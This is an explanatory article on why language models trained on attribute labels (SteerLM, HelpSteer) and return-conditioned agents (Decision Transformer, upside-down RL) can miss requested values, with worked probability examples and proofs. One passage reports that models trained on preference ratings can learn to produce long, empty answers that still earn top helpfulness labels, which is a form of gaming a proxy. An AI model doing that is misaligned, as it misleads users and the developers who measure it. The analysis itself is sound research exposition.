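# Why models trained on attribute labels can fail to deliver the values requested

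## How a model is trained to produce requested attribute values

Attribute conditioning trains a language model so that users can set properties of its output with numbers. Developers score the training texts for attributes such as helpfulness, toxicity or length, and the model learns to write text that matches the scores placed before it. Users then supply the scores they want when they run the model. A closely related technique exists in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting to collect reward. The agent learns from records of past play which actions went with which final scores, and its user then requests a high score. Both techniques rely on the same idea from probability, and both tend to fail when a request goes beyond what the training data contained.

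A user might want answers that are useful, short and free of insults. In the format of NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for training models of this kind, that request is written as the string `helpfulness:4,verbosity:0,toxicity:0`. The tutorial's own string has nine attributes, including humour, creativity and correctness. The program inserts the string after the user's question, just before where the answer will begin.

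The numbers get their meaning from people's ratings of texts. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which about 200 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their guidelines define helpfulness as how useful the response is overall, and a low-verbosity response as one that gets to the point without extra words. The toxicity scores came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, and Wang and colleagues rescaled those scores to the same range.

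Three training texts might answer the question "What is gravity?" The first explains in one plain sentence that things with mass pull on each other, and an annotator scores it 4 for helpfulness, 0 for verbosity and 0 for toxicity. The second is a six-paragraph essay on Newton, Einstein and the tides, which scores 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity. The third tells the user to look it up and calls them an idiot, so it scores 0 for helpfulness, 0 for verbosity and high for toxicity. These scores are the texts' attribute labels, and all three texts stay in the training set.

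### Fine-tuning with and without labels

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already trained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with responses. Each training step adjusts the model to make the response in the example more probable. Writing x for the prompt and y_t for the t-th token of the response, the quantity that training drives down is

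−Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

The model learns to imitate its training data by approximating P(response | prompt), the distribution of responses in the data for a given prompt. If one response in ten is an insult, the model learns to produce insults at about that rate.

Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning changes one thing. As Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, set it up, the labels v stand before the response, and the loss becomes

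−Σ_t log P(y_t | v, x, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

The sum covers only the response tokens, so the model learns P(response | prompt, labels), not how to guess labels. The insulting reply about gravity is now useful for training because the model learns from it what text with a high toxicity label looks like. A request for toxicity 0 then steers the model away from such text. Dong and colleagues therefore kept all 48,800 conversations in their copy of Open Assistant, good and bad.

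Rating every text by hand is expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called an attribute predictor, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs the scores. The predictor can label any collection of conversations, so the texts and the ratings may come from different sources. In the *HelpSteer* experiments, the final model learned to imitate only Open Assistant texts, but the scores placed before those texts came from a predictor trained on both the Open Assistant and HelpSteer datasets.

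The training objective doesn't check whether text the model generates has the requested attribute values. In the training data, each response was written first, and a rater or predictor then labeled it as accurately as possible. At run time, the values come first and the model must write a response to match them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a gap in the original SteerLM method, which does not explicitly enforce the values the user requests.

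### Asking an agent for a return

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the same arrangement. An agent in a given state (such as the position on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot) takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and the behaviour policy is whatever produced the data, such as an earlier agent, a human player or random button-pressing. Conventional methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to and shift the policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

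Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving an agent reward as an input instead of having it predict reward. After a stretch of experience, the reward collected and the time taken are known, so the agent's actions are a correct demonstration of the command "get this much reward within this much time". The agent learns to map that command to those actions by ordinary supervised training. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) ran the first experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, and Kumar and colleagues published a similar method, reward-conditioned policies, the same year. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups the three papers together and describes using such an agent by setting the reward input to the maximum at run time.

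These early agents kept collecting experience as they learned. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a fixed log of past episodes, using a transformer, the architecture that language models use. Its training data are sequences of triples, each containing the return from that step to the end of the episode, the state, and the action. The network learns a return-conditioned policy by reading the last few dozen triples and predicting the action.

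To run the model, the user supplies the starting state and a target return, perhaps what an expert would score. The model outputs an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The program subtracts that reward from the target, and the model acts again on the reduced target. If the target is 90 and the first action earns 10 points, the target for the second action is 80, and it stays at 80 if that action earns nothing. The subtraction keeps the input consistent with the training data, where the number at each step was the total reward still to come. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a small network of nodes. They trained the model only on random walks, deducted one point for each step away from the goal, and requested the highest possible return. The model then produced shortest paths, although no one had deliberately demonstrated any.

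A prompt corresponds to a state, a response to an action, and an attribute label to a return. The match is imperfect. Chen and colleagues point out that text models mostly use a constant label, whereas a requested return has to shrink as the episode goes on.

Conditional text generation developed separately. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017 and then to CTRL, a 2019 language model that Keskar and colleagues trained with control codes. The codes came from structure the text already had, such as its web address or the Reddit forum it appeared on. Later work used labels for preferred and dispreferred text, and attribute scores like those in SteerLM. Castillo and colleagues' own model conditions on 844 groups of features that another network had discovered in text, and a user can mark each group as wanted or unwanted. Part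 of the reason for this design is that a developer who trains on a short list of hand-picked labels has to retrain from the start to change them.

### What the conditioned model computes

Suppose training goes as well as it possibly could, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them. What has the model then learned? The answer takes two lines. The probability that the data contain a given response together with a given label, for some prompt, factors in two ways:

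P(label | prompt) × P(response | prompt, label) = P(response | prompt) × P(label | prompt, response).

Dividing by the first term gives Bayes' rule:

P(response | prompt, label) = P(response | prompt) × P(label | prompt, response) / P(label | prompt).

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same expression for agents in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, with the state in place of the prompt, the action in place of the response and the return in place of the label. Wang and colleagues use it for text in *HelpSteer2*. The first factor on the right-hand side of the expression is the behaviour policy, which is how likely the people or models that produced the data were to write the response. The second is how often that response earned the requested label. The denominator is the coverage, the probability that the behaviour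 policy produces the requested value for this prompt.

The conditioned model is the behaviour policy with its answers reweighted. Suppose the training data contain only two answers to the gravity question, one short and one long, and the user requests helpfulness 4 and verbosity 0. Raters gave the short answer exactly those scores 60 per cent of the time and otherwise marked it down a point somewhere. Hurried raters gave the long answer the same scores 5 per cent of the time.

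| | Share of the data | Chance of earning the label | Product | Share after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Long answer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The products add up to a coverage of 0.16, and dividing each product by 0.16 gives the last column. The request raises the share of short answers from one in five to three in four, but a quarter of the answers are still long even though the model fits its data perfectly.

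If the short answer makes up only 1 per cent of the data and everything else stays the same, its product falls to 0.006, the long answer's rises to 0.0495, and the short answer appears about 11 per cent of the time after the request. The request still makes the short answer about eleven times as likely, but nearly nine users in ten get the long one. This happens because the short answer is rare and a few labels are wrong, so mislabelled long answers outnumber correctly labelled short ones. With flawless labels, the long answer's product would be zero and the model would always give the short answer when asked, however rare it was in the data.

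Two limits follow from the formula. A response's chance of earning the label cannot exceed 1, so requesting that label can multiply the response's probability by at most one over the coverage. A response that the behaviour policy never produces has a probability of zero under any request. Real networks do not strictly obey the second limit, because they generalise across gaps in the data. A language model also retains patterns from its earlier training, so it can write responses that the fine-tuning set lacks. The formula does not predict whether those responses will have the requested value.

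### Common, rare, out-of-range and unseen requests

A model can more easily deliver a requested value that is common in its training data. Responses in *HelpSteer* average 3.3 out of 4 for coherence, so a model trained on it gets many examples of coherence 4, on nearly every kind of prompt.

A rare value appears in the training data, but in few examples, and requests for rare values can be ordinary. The same responses average 1.44 for complexity, with a standard deviation of 0.82, so a score of 4 is about three standard deviations above the mean. Yet Wang and colleagues request complexity 4 by default, and the example in NVIDIA's tutorial uses the same value. Coverage also varies with the prompt. Many good answers to "What is gravity?" are short, but there may be almost no full wedding speeches that score 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, even if both scores are common in the dataset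 as a whole.

An out-of-range request asks for a single value beyond any in training. This can easily happen with returns, because a game score often has no obvious maximum. Schmidhuber hoped from the start that agents would extrapolate to "even more reward within even less time", and one of his suggested settings asks for twice the highest reward the agent has ever achieved. Ratings have a fixed maximum, so for text the problem arises mainly when the training data don't reach it, for instance when a scale runs to 4 but no training text scored above 3. For any out-of-range request, coverage is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The network still produces an output because it accepts any number as input, and Chen and colleagues saw some successful extrapolation in the Atari game Seaquest. Unlike a model trained on a fixed log, an agent that keeps learning as it plays can also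 recover from a request that was too high, because the attempt is added to its training data, labeled with the reward it actually earned.

The remaining case is the unseen combination, where each value occurs in training but never together with the others. With many attributes, most combinations are unseen. Nine attributes with five values each allow 1,953,125 combinations, and Open Assistant has roughly 59,000 conversations. Most of the missing combinations are probably harmless, since a model that has learned how toxicity and complexity each affect a text can plausibly combine them. Others are missing because their values conflict. In *HelpSteer2* the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, and a response that is very helpful and wholly incorrect hardly makes sense. Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06 there, so the overall correlation gives no reason to think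 a response can't be both helpful and brief. When Dong and colleagues had their model generate extra training responses, they cautiously requested only combinations that already occurred in the labelled data.

### How a request can fail

The simplest failure is that the output misses the requested value. If a user requests verbosity 0 and the response rates a 2, the steering error is 2. A model can make such errors even when its output changes with the request. Suppose requests for verbosity 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 yield responses that average 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5. The averages rise in the right order, but they are off by 1.5 points at both ends of the scale.

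A model can also deliver the requested value but change something else about the output. This side effect occurs because the reweighting selects whole responses rather than individual attributes, so it also favours whatever tended to accompany the requested label in the data. Dong and colleagues asked SteerLM to tell a joke with humour set to 6 or lower on a scale that ended at 9, and the model replied that it did not know any. They count this as an advantage for a chatbot that has to stay formal, but a user who wanted a joke with a dry delivery gets no joke. The user could request high helpfulness along with low humour. However, if the two seldom appeared together in the training data, at least on prompts that ask for jokes, that combination is rare or unseen, and a steering error is likely instead.

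The hardest failure to notice occurs when an output gets the requested label but lacks the quality the label is meant to measure. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on human preferences can learn to associate length with helpfulness and prioritise it over substance. If raters gave long answers with little content a 4 for helpfulness, training a model to produce a 4 will make such answers more likely, as designed. An attribute predictor trained on the same ratings will also score these answers 4, so the measured steering error will be zero. Only a measure without the raters' bias towards length, such as a fact check, can reveal the problem. This is one reason Wang and colleagues had annotators score verbosity separately, since training on both labels gives a model at least some chance to learn the difference between length and helpfulness.

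## What has been proved about conditioning on a desired outcome

Most proofs about requested values concern return-conditioned agents, because their rewards are exact numbers and a researcher can write down every probability in a small enough environment. Researchers usually start by assuming that the agent has trained perfectly and therefore applies Bayes' rule exactly. Even then, the agent can fail to achieve a return that appears in its training data, and one reason is that the return may have depended on luck.

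### Returns that came from luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a one-move game with three actions. The safe action always pays 1 point. Gamble A and Gamble B can each win or lose, and both lose points on average. The training data comes from a player who picks at random, so each action makes up a third of it. Gamble B pays exactly 1 point half the time, but it averages −2.5 because its losses are heavy. Gamble A never pays exactly 1. A user then requests a reward of 1.

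| | Share of the data | Chance of paying 1 | Product | Share after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Safe action | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The products add up to a coverage of 1/2. The agent takes the safe action two times in three and Gamble B one time in three, so its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. That beats the random player, whose average is below −0.5, but the user still loses points on average, when the safe action would have earned 1 point every time. More training data would not change the result, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

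In the training games that ended with 1 point, Gamble B won every time, because the games it lost ended with a different score. The agent learns from those games to take Gamble B one time in three, but it can't control whether the gamble wins.

Paster and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They call a goal consistently achievable if the agent reaches it every time a user requests it. They prove that, for any goal with some coverage, a perfectly trained agent can do this if and only if

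P(next state | history so far) = P(next state | history so far, goal reached).

The left-hand side describes how the environment responds in general, and the right-hand side describes how it responded in the training episodes that reached the goal. When they are equal, reaching the goal did not depend on chance in the environment. Gamble B breaks the condition because it wins half of its games overall but all of those that ended with 1 point. An environment without chance always satisfies the condition, since repeating the actions that earned a return once will earn it again.

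In the proof, the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The conditioned agent takes its action probabilities from the successful training episodes. If the environment also responds with the same probabilities as in those episodes, the product equals the episode's probability among the successful ones, so the agent always reaches the goal. Conversely, if the agent always reaches the goal, learning that one of its episodes succeeded adds no information about how the environment behaved. The result holds for agents that see the whole history of an episode. In an earlier draft, Paster and colleagues relied on agents that see only the current state, until Yang and colleagues found a counterexample.

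Paster and colleagues used the theorem to build a remedy called ESPER, which labels each episode with the average return of a group of episodes that differ only by luck. Every game of Gamble B is then labeled −2.5, whether it was won or lost, so a request for 1 leads only to the safe action.

### How far the return can fall short

Few environments are entirely free of chance, so it matters how much a little of it can cost. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit:

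requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. Every action in every state has one normal result, consisting of a particular reward and next state, and the probability of any other result is at most ε. The starting state may be random, and α is the lowest coverage of the requested return across the possible starting states. The theorem also requires the program to subtract each reward from the request as the episode goes on, as Decision Transformer does.

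Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps and one action in a thousand has an abnormal result. With a coverage of 0.5, the average return can fall short of the request by at most 0.001 × (2 + 2) × 100 = 0.4 points. This limit rises to 1.2 points with a coverage of 0.1 and to 10.2 points with a coverage of 0.01. The last limit is more than the highest possible return, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that coverage.

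The derivation of the formula starts with the case where nothing abnormal happens. The probability that the agent takes a given sequence of actions is then a product of Bayes' rule fractions, one for each step. The numerator of each fraction cancels with the denominator of the next. This leaves the behaviour policy's probability of the sequence, divided by the coverage at the start and multiplied by 1 if the sequence earns the requested return or by 0 if it doesn't. Sequences that earn any other return therefore get no probability. Abnormal results make the cancellation inexact by up to ε(1/α + 1) at each of the H steps, and missing the requested return loses at most H points, which gives ε(1/α + 1)H². A further εH² covers abnormal results that occur while the agent is running. If ε is zero, the whole limit is zero for any coverage above zero.

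A one-step example from the same work, with ε = 0.1, shows how much chance can lower the reward. Half of the training data records a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.9. The other half records a gamble that gives 1 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise gives 0. When a user requests 1, the highest reward in the data, the agent always gambles because the safe action never gives exactly 1. Its average reward is 0.1, although the behaviour policy averaged 0.5. Coverage is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the theorem's limit is 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2, which is uninformative because rewards cannot exceed 1.

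The user could have avoided this by requesting 0.9, which only the safe action returns. In another example, no request makes the agent always choose the better action. A good action scores 1 point 90 per cent of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10 per cent of the time. The policy otherwise takes a bad action, which scores 1 point 10 per cent of the time. Each action therefore produces a score of 1 in 9 per cent of all cases, so an agent asked for 1 picks each action half the time and averages 0.5 points, when always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting that lowers the average to about 0.11. The short answer about gravity ran into the same difficulty, because a common choice that rarely succeeds can produce at least as many successes as a rare choice that usually does.

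### Requests with little or no coverage

Like Bayes' rule, the theorem does not cover out-of-range requests, because its bound contains 1/α and α is zero for them. The network's action then depends only on how it generalises. It may extrapolate sensibly, fall back on the behaviour policy's usual actions or do something else.

The same problem arises for combinations of values that don't appear in the training data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that receive two requests at once, one for the return and one for the total safety cost, such as the number of collisions. Its theorem requires the training data to cover the two requested values together. If a third of the training episodes are fast and another third are safe, but no episode is both, the data covers each request well but not the combination.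 Similarly, a dataset can contain many responses with helpfulness 4 and many with verbosity 0, but none with both.

Wachi and colleagues also strengthen Brandfonbrener's inequality, which only limits how far a return can fall below the request. Their theorem covers errors in both directions, since a user who asks for a moderate safety cost or moderate verbosity also cares about overshooting. It also allows continuous values, for which coverage has to be a probability density because any exact number has probability zero. For an agent trained on n episodes, the theorem splits the steering error into a small bias that remains however much data there is, a random part proportional to H²/√n, and a remainder that becomes negligible as n grows. Under suitable conditions, the random part changes smoothly with the request, so measuring the error at a few requests can help predict it at nearby ones.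 Wachi and colleagues use this to adjust the request until the agent gives the desired result.

For rare values, the trouble is the amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second limit, on the gap between the ideal conditioned agent and one trained on a finite dataset:

average return of the ideal agent − average return of the trained agent ≤ (C/α)H²√(2L).

L is the average distance between the trained agent's action probabilities and the correct ones. C is the largest factor by which the ideal agent visits any state more often than the behaviour policy did. Coverage must now be at least α in every state, not only at the start. α appears because training minimises an average over all the returns in the data. A return that occurs once in a thousand episodes contributes about a thousandth of that average, so the agent's action probabilities for that return can be badly wrong while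 L stays small.

When coverage drops by a factor of ten, L has to fall by a factor of a hundred to keep the same guarantee. In the analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so keeping the guarantee would take 10,000 times as many episodes. This is a worst case, and they do not know whether the fourth root is the true rate. A network that shares what it learns across returns may need far fewer episodes. That sharing is also the main argument for conditioning over imitating only the highest-scoring episodes, a simpler method that has a similar guarantee but discards the rest of the data.

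### Good returns that are missing from the data

Coverage can be tiny even in a deterministic environment where the behaviour policy often makes good choices. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, an agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch it collects 1 point per step until its first mistake, and the behaviour policy takes the right action one time in ten. On the worse branch it collects half a point per step, and the behaviour policy takes the right action half the time.

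To collect 3 points on the better branch, the behaviour policy has to be right three times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.1³, or one in a thousand. To collect 3 points on the worse branch, it has to be right six times in a row, which has a probability of about 0.5⁶, or one in 64. A request for 3 points therefore sends the agent to the worse branch, as does a request for any other whole number of points below H/2. Only a return above H/2 identifies the better branch, because the worse one can't produce it. The behaviour policy earns such a return at most once in 10^(H/2) episodes, which is one in ten billion for episodes of 20 steps. A conventional method, which estimates the value of each action from the value of the states it leads to, needs only a reasonable number of examples of each individual step.

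A related failure is that return-conditioned agents generally can't do stitching, which means joining the good part of one episode to the good part of another. In a two-step example from the same work, a robot starts in either a hall or a side room, and both lead into a corridor with the goal at its end. Every training run from the side room enters the corridor and reaches the goal for 1 point. Half of the runs from the hall enter the corridor but then turn away from the goal, and the other half go the wrong way at once.

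All runs from the hall earned 0, so a request for 1 from there is out of range, even though many runs in the dataset earned 1. If the user requests 0, the robot enters the corridor half the time and then turns away, because that is how runs that earned 0 continued. A conventional method would calculate that the corridor is worth 1 point and that the robot should enter it. The counterpart for text is a prompt whose training responses were either brief or helpful but never both.

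*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is general. For any return-conditioned method whose agent sees only the current state and the return still to come, there is an environment with deterministic transitions, and a dataset containing every action in every state, on which the agent falls at least half a point short of the best return. The proof uses two environments that have different rewards but produce identical training data, because the data record only the return still to come and not the reward at each step, so no method can tell from the data which environment it is in. The paper also proves that a decision transformer with any length of history fails at stitching with a probability above zero, so letting the agent see more of its history doesn't solve the problem.

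Zhou and colleagues also construct environments that favour return-conditioned agents over conventional methods. In these environments, a return-conditioned agent needs only a small network of fixed size, provided the data include expert episodes, whereas a standard conventional method needs a network that grows with the number of states. To address the stitching problem, they supply the missing coverage by training a model of the environment and using it to simulate new episodes. They then train the return-conditioned agent on the best of these episodes.

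Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, change the request instead. At every state, their method sets the request to the highest return that any training episode earned from that point on, regardless of the request a step earlier. In the hall, the request would be 0 and the robot would enter the corridor half the time. In the corridor, the request would rise to 1 and the robot would go to the goal. It would succeed on half its runs, whereas the standard procedure never succeeds. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best route that the data support.

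Liu and colleagues prove that their one-step rule does at least as well as any request that shrinks in the standard way. This result can hold only in environments without chance. In the example with the sure reward of 0.9, the highest reward on record is 1, so the rule would choose the gamble and average 0.1, whereas an ordinary request for 0.9 gets 0.9. Their guarantee for finite data also requires the data to include some minimum coverage of the best return from each state. The rule makes better use of the returns in a dataset, but it has no guarantee for returns beyond those in the data.

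### Imitating success

The results so far compare an agent with the user's request or with the best possible agent. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares it with the behaviour policy and reaches a more favourable conclusion. In that paper, each episode is labelled a success or a failure, and the agent is trained to imitate the actions in the successful ones. If the label is faithful, meaning that a higher success rate is exactly what the developer wants, then perfect conditioning on success never lowers the success rate below the behaviour policy's. This holds from every state, whether or not the environment involves chance.

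A success label can be faithful to the reward even when rewards fall between 0 and 1. The developer could mark an episode with a reward of 0.7 as a success with 70 per cent probability. The expected success rate then equals the average reward, so raising one raises the other.

Russo also proves that three quantities are exactly equal at every state:

- The relative improvement is how much the chance of success rises, as a fraction of its old value, when the conditioned agent chooses one action and the behaviour policy continues from there.
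- The policy change is Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability, with the sum taken over all actions.
- The action-influence is the variance of the chance of success across the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean.

The equality follows from Bayes' rule. Conditioning multiplies each action's probability by q/m, where q is that action's chance of success and m is the average chance over all actions. The new chance of success is therefore the average of q²/m. Subtracting m and then dividing by m gives the variance of q divided by m², which is the action-influence. Putting the new probabilities into the formula for policy change gives the same expression.

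A bandit is a problem with a single decision, which arm to pull. Russo's example has two arms, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the behaviour policy pulls each equally often. Half of all pulls succeed. Of the successful pulls, 49.5 per cent used the worse arm and 50.5 per cent the better one, so an agent conditioned on success pulls the arms with those probabilities. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1 per cent of the gap. The relative improvement is 0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001, and the policy change and the action-influence are also 0.0001.

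This agent has learned correctly from the successes, but they contain almost no information about which arm is better. Russo describes the typical failure of success conditioning as excessive caution, meaning that it barely changes the behaviour policy. A developer can detect this without collecting new outputs or ratings, by measuring the policy change from the two models' action probabilities on successful examples the developer already has. Russo leaves open how well this measure works in large-scale training.

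The conditioned agent is most cautious with rare actions. Russo proves that, to a first approximation, it makes the largest improvement possible for a policy change of its size. The formula for policy change divides by an action's old probability, so giving a rare action a large share counts as a large change. If the size of the change is fixed, the largest share a rare action can get grows only with the square root of its old probability. An action that the behaviour policy took once in 10,000 times could rise to roughly 1 per cent.

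### Stricter definitions of success

A developer may try to get a larger improvement by counting only exceptional episodes as successes. Russo uses a 100-armed bandit to show both the benefit and the danger of this. One arm gives a reward of about 0.9 on nearly every pull. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are usually close to either 0 or 1. The behaviour policy pulls all the arms equally often.

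In Russo's version, the spread of payments varies somewhat from arm to arm. The effect is easy to calculate if all 99 ordinary arms instead have the spread in the middle of Russo's range.

| What counts as success | Share of pulls on the special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

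A threshold of 0.8 works better than the faithful label because it separates the arms more sharply. The special arm passes it 92 per cent of the time and an ordinary arm 30 per cent. The special arm rarely passes a threshold of 0.99, and an ordinary arm is about four times as likely to pass it. With that threshold, the agent favours arms with erratic rewards and does worse than if the developer had done nothing.

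Russo gives an exact formula for the trade-off. The improvement from a substitute label, divided by the improvement from the faithful one, equals √(substitute action-influence / faithful action-influence) × correlation. The correlation is between how good each action looks under one label and under the other. A stricter threshold can increase the first factor while lowering the correlation, and once the correlation turns negative, conditioning does harm. The common practice of requesting the maximum return resembles setting a very strict threshold, so it carries this risk wherever chance affects the return.

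### Why the favourable and unfavourable results agree

By Russo's standard, the agent improves greatly in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example of the rare good action. The behaviour policy averaged 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 points, and requesting 1 raised this to 0.5. The relative improvement is 178 per cent, which is also the action-influence and the policy change, but 0.5 is still far below the possible 0.9. A guarantee that the agent won't get worse is therefore compatible with a proof that it won't become the best.

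In the example with the sure 0.9, by contrast, requesting 1 lowered the agent's average reward from 0.5 to 0.1. The label was "earned exactly 1", which is not faithful to the average reward. With a faithful label, the safe action would succeed 90 per cent of the time and the gamble 10 per cent. An agent conditioned on success would then choose the safe action nine times in ten and average 0.82.

But Russo's theorem also applies to the label "earned exactly 1", if success means earning exactly 1. Conditioning on that label doubled the rate of exact hits, from 5 per cent of episodes under the behaviour policy to 10 per cent. It also raised the average steering error from 0.5 to 0.9, because the conditioned agent favours the gamble, which usually misses by a full point, over the safe action, which always misses by 0.1.

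If a user requests verbosity 2 and success means a rating of exactly 2, perfect conditioning can't make that rating less common than it was in the training data for that prompt, but it can move the other ratings further from 2. The theorem doesn't cover attributes outside the request, so it rules out no side effects on them.

### Repeated rounds of training

A developer can run the conditioned agent, label its new episodes and train again, and each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action. In the example of the rare good action, its share rises from 10 per cent to 50, then 90, then about 99. With the two nearly equal arms, reaching 99 per cent would take about 230 rounds. Perfect conditioning on a faithful label never lowers the success rate, but Russo warns that progress can stall because nothing in the procedure makes the agent try actions it has stopped taking.

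*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated training for agents that receive a goal and a deadline. It proves that the agent converges to the best policy in an environment without chance, and that adding a sufficiently small amount of chance does little harm after any fixed number of training rounds. It proves the same for an unlimited number of rounds in two special cases, and for a version that mixes some random actions into the policy each round. But in some environments that already contain chance, an arbitrarily small change in the environment's probabilities can make the agent's success rate jump. These results assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and perfect training, so they don't cover the errors of a real network.

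### Text as an environment without chance

Writing text one token at a time involves no luck of the kind that misled the agent in Paster and colleagues' game. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. After the prompt, the only randomness is in the model's own choice of tokens. Prompts vary unpredictably, but the theorems allow a random starting state. If a response's label depends only on the text, then ε is zero and a perfectly trained model delivers any requested value that has some coverage for the prompt.

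A label depends partly on chance when different raters would give the same text different scores. A label for a whole conversation also depends partly on chance, because the model doesn't control what the user writes. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks that involve chance.

Russo also bounds the effect of imperfect training on the success rate of text models. A trained model's success rate differs from that of the ideal conditioned model by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the trained model's excess loss over the ideal model on successful examples. M is a penalty for distribution shift, which occurs when a model meets situations at run time in different proportions from those in its training data. This happens to a game agent because successful episodes contain lucky events that don't recur as often when the agent plays, so it reaches states that its training examples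 seldom or never showed.

For text, M equals 1, its lowest possible value. The ideal model chooses each next token with the same probability as in the successful responses, and the tokens alone determine the next state, so it reaches each partial response exactly as often as that partial response occurs among the successful ones. The penalty disappears, leaving only the training error. An excess loss of 0.02 per response puts the success rate within √0.01, or 10 percentage points, of the ideal model's.

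That standard is demanding because Δ is the total over the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, 0.02 allows an average excess of 0.0001 per token. If the average excess is 0.01 per token, Δ is 2 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two success rates can never differ by more than 1. Δ is also measured only on examples with the requested label, so a low loss over the whole dataset does not show that the model has learned a rare label.

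## When a label reflects more than the text

The guarantee for text models holds only if a label depends solely on the prompt and the response. In practice, a label can also depend on who gave the rating, what the user wrote next, or facts that only the author could see.

### Raters who disagree

The raters for HelpSteer2 disagreed a good deal at first. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It started at 0.465 for helpfulness, 0.342 for verbosity and 0.169 for coherence. The original HelpSteer has only one rating per response, so we can't tell from its labels whether a second rater would have given the same score.

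An invented example illustrates how this can affect a request for the top score. Suppose half the responses in a dataset are steady and half are divisive. A rater gives a steady response a 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise a 3, for an average of 3.2. A rater gives a divisive response a 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 0, for an average of 1.6. The whole dataset averages 2.4.

The developer collects one rating per response, and a user requests a 4. Divisive responses receive a 4 twice as often as steady ones, so the model writes a divisive response two times in three. Steady responses average 3.2 and divisive ones 1.6, so the mean rating falls to 1/3 × 3.2 + 2/3 × 1.6 = 2.13, which is lower than if the user had requested no rating. The request raises the share of 4s from 30 to 33 per cent, but it also produces many more 0s.

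The faithful label that Russo describes avoids this. If each response is labelled a success with probability equal to its rating divided by 4, steady responses succeed 80 per cent of the time and divisive ones 40 per cent. Requesting a success then yields a steady response two times in three and raises the mean rating to 2.67.

If the developer knew which type each response was, they could remove the luck by labelling each type with its most likely score. Steady responses would get a 3 and divisive ones a 0, and a request for 3 would always produce a steady response. But no example would have the label 4 any more, so a request for 4 would be out of range. A user who sees a scale from 0 to 4 would have no warning of this.

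In practice developers don't know the types, so they collect several ratings. With three ratings per response and a rounded average, a steady response gets the label 4 if at least two raters give it a 4 (probability 0.104), and a divisive one only if all three do (probability 0.064). A request for 4 now gives a mean of 2.59. With many more raters, the averages settle near 3.2 for steady responses and 1.6 for divisive ones, and the label 4 disappears again.

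How the developer combines the ratings also matters. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recruited at least three raters per response, added two more if the first three differed by over 2 points on helpfulness, and kept the three ratings that agreed most. In the invented dataset, five ratings of a divisive response always include three that match, so the response gets the label 4 whenever at least three of the five raters like it. This happens 32 per cent of the time. Steady responses still get that label 10 per cent of the time, and the mean after a request for 4 drops to 1.99, lower than with a single rating.

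| How the developer sets the label | Request | Share of steady responses | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | none | 50% | 2.40 |
| One rating | 4 | 33% | 2.13 |
| Success with probability rating/4 | success | 67% | 2.67 |
| Rounded average of three ratings | 4 | 62% | 2.59 |
| Three closest ratings of up to five | 4 | 25% | 1.99 |
| Most likely score | 3 | 100% | 3.20 |

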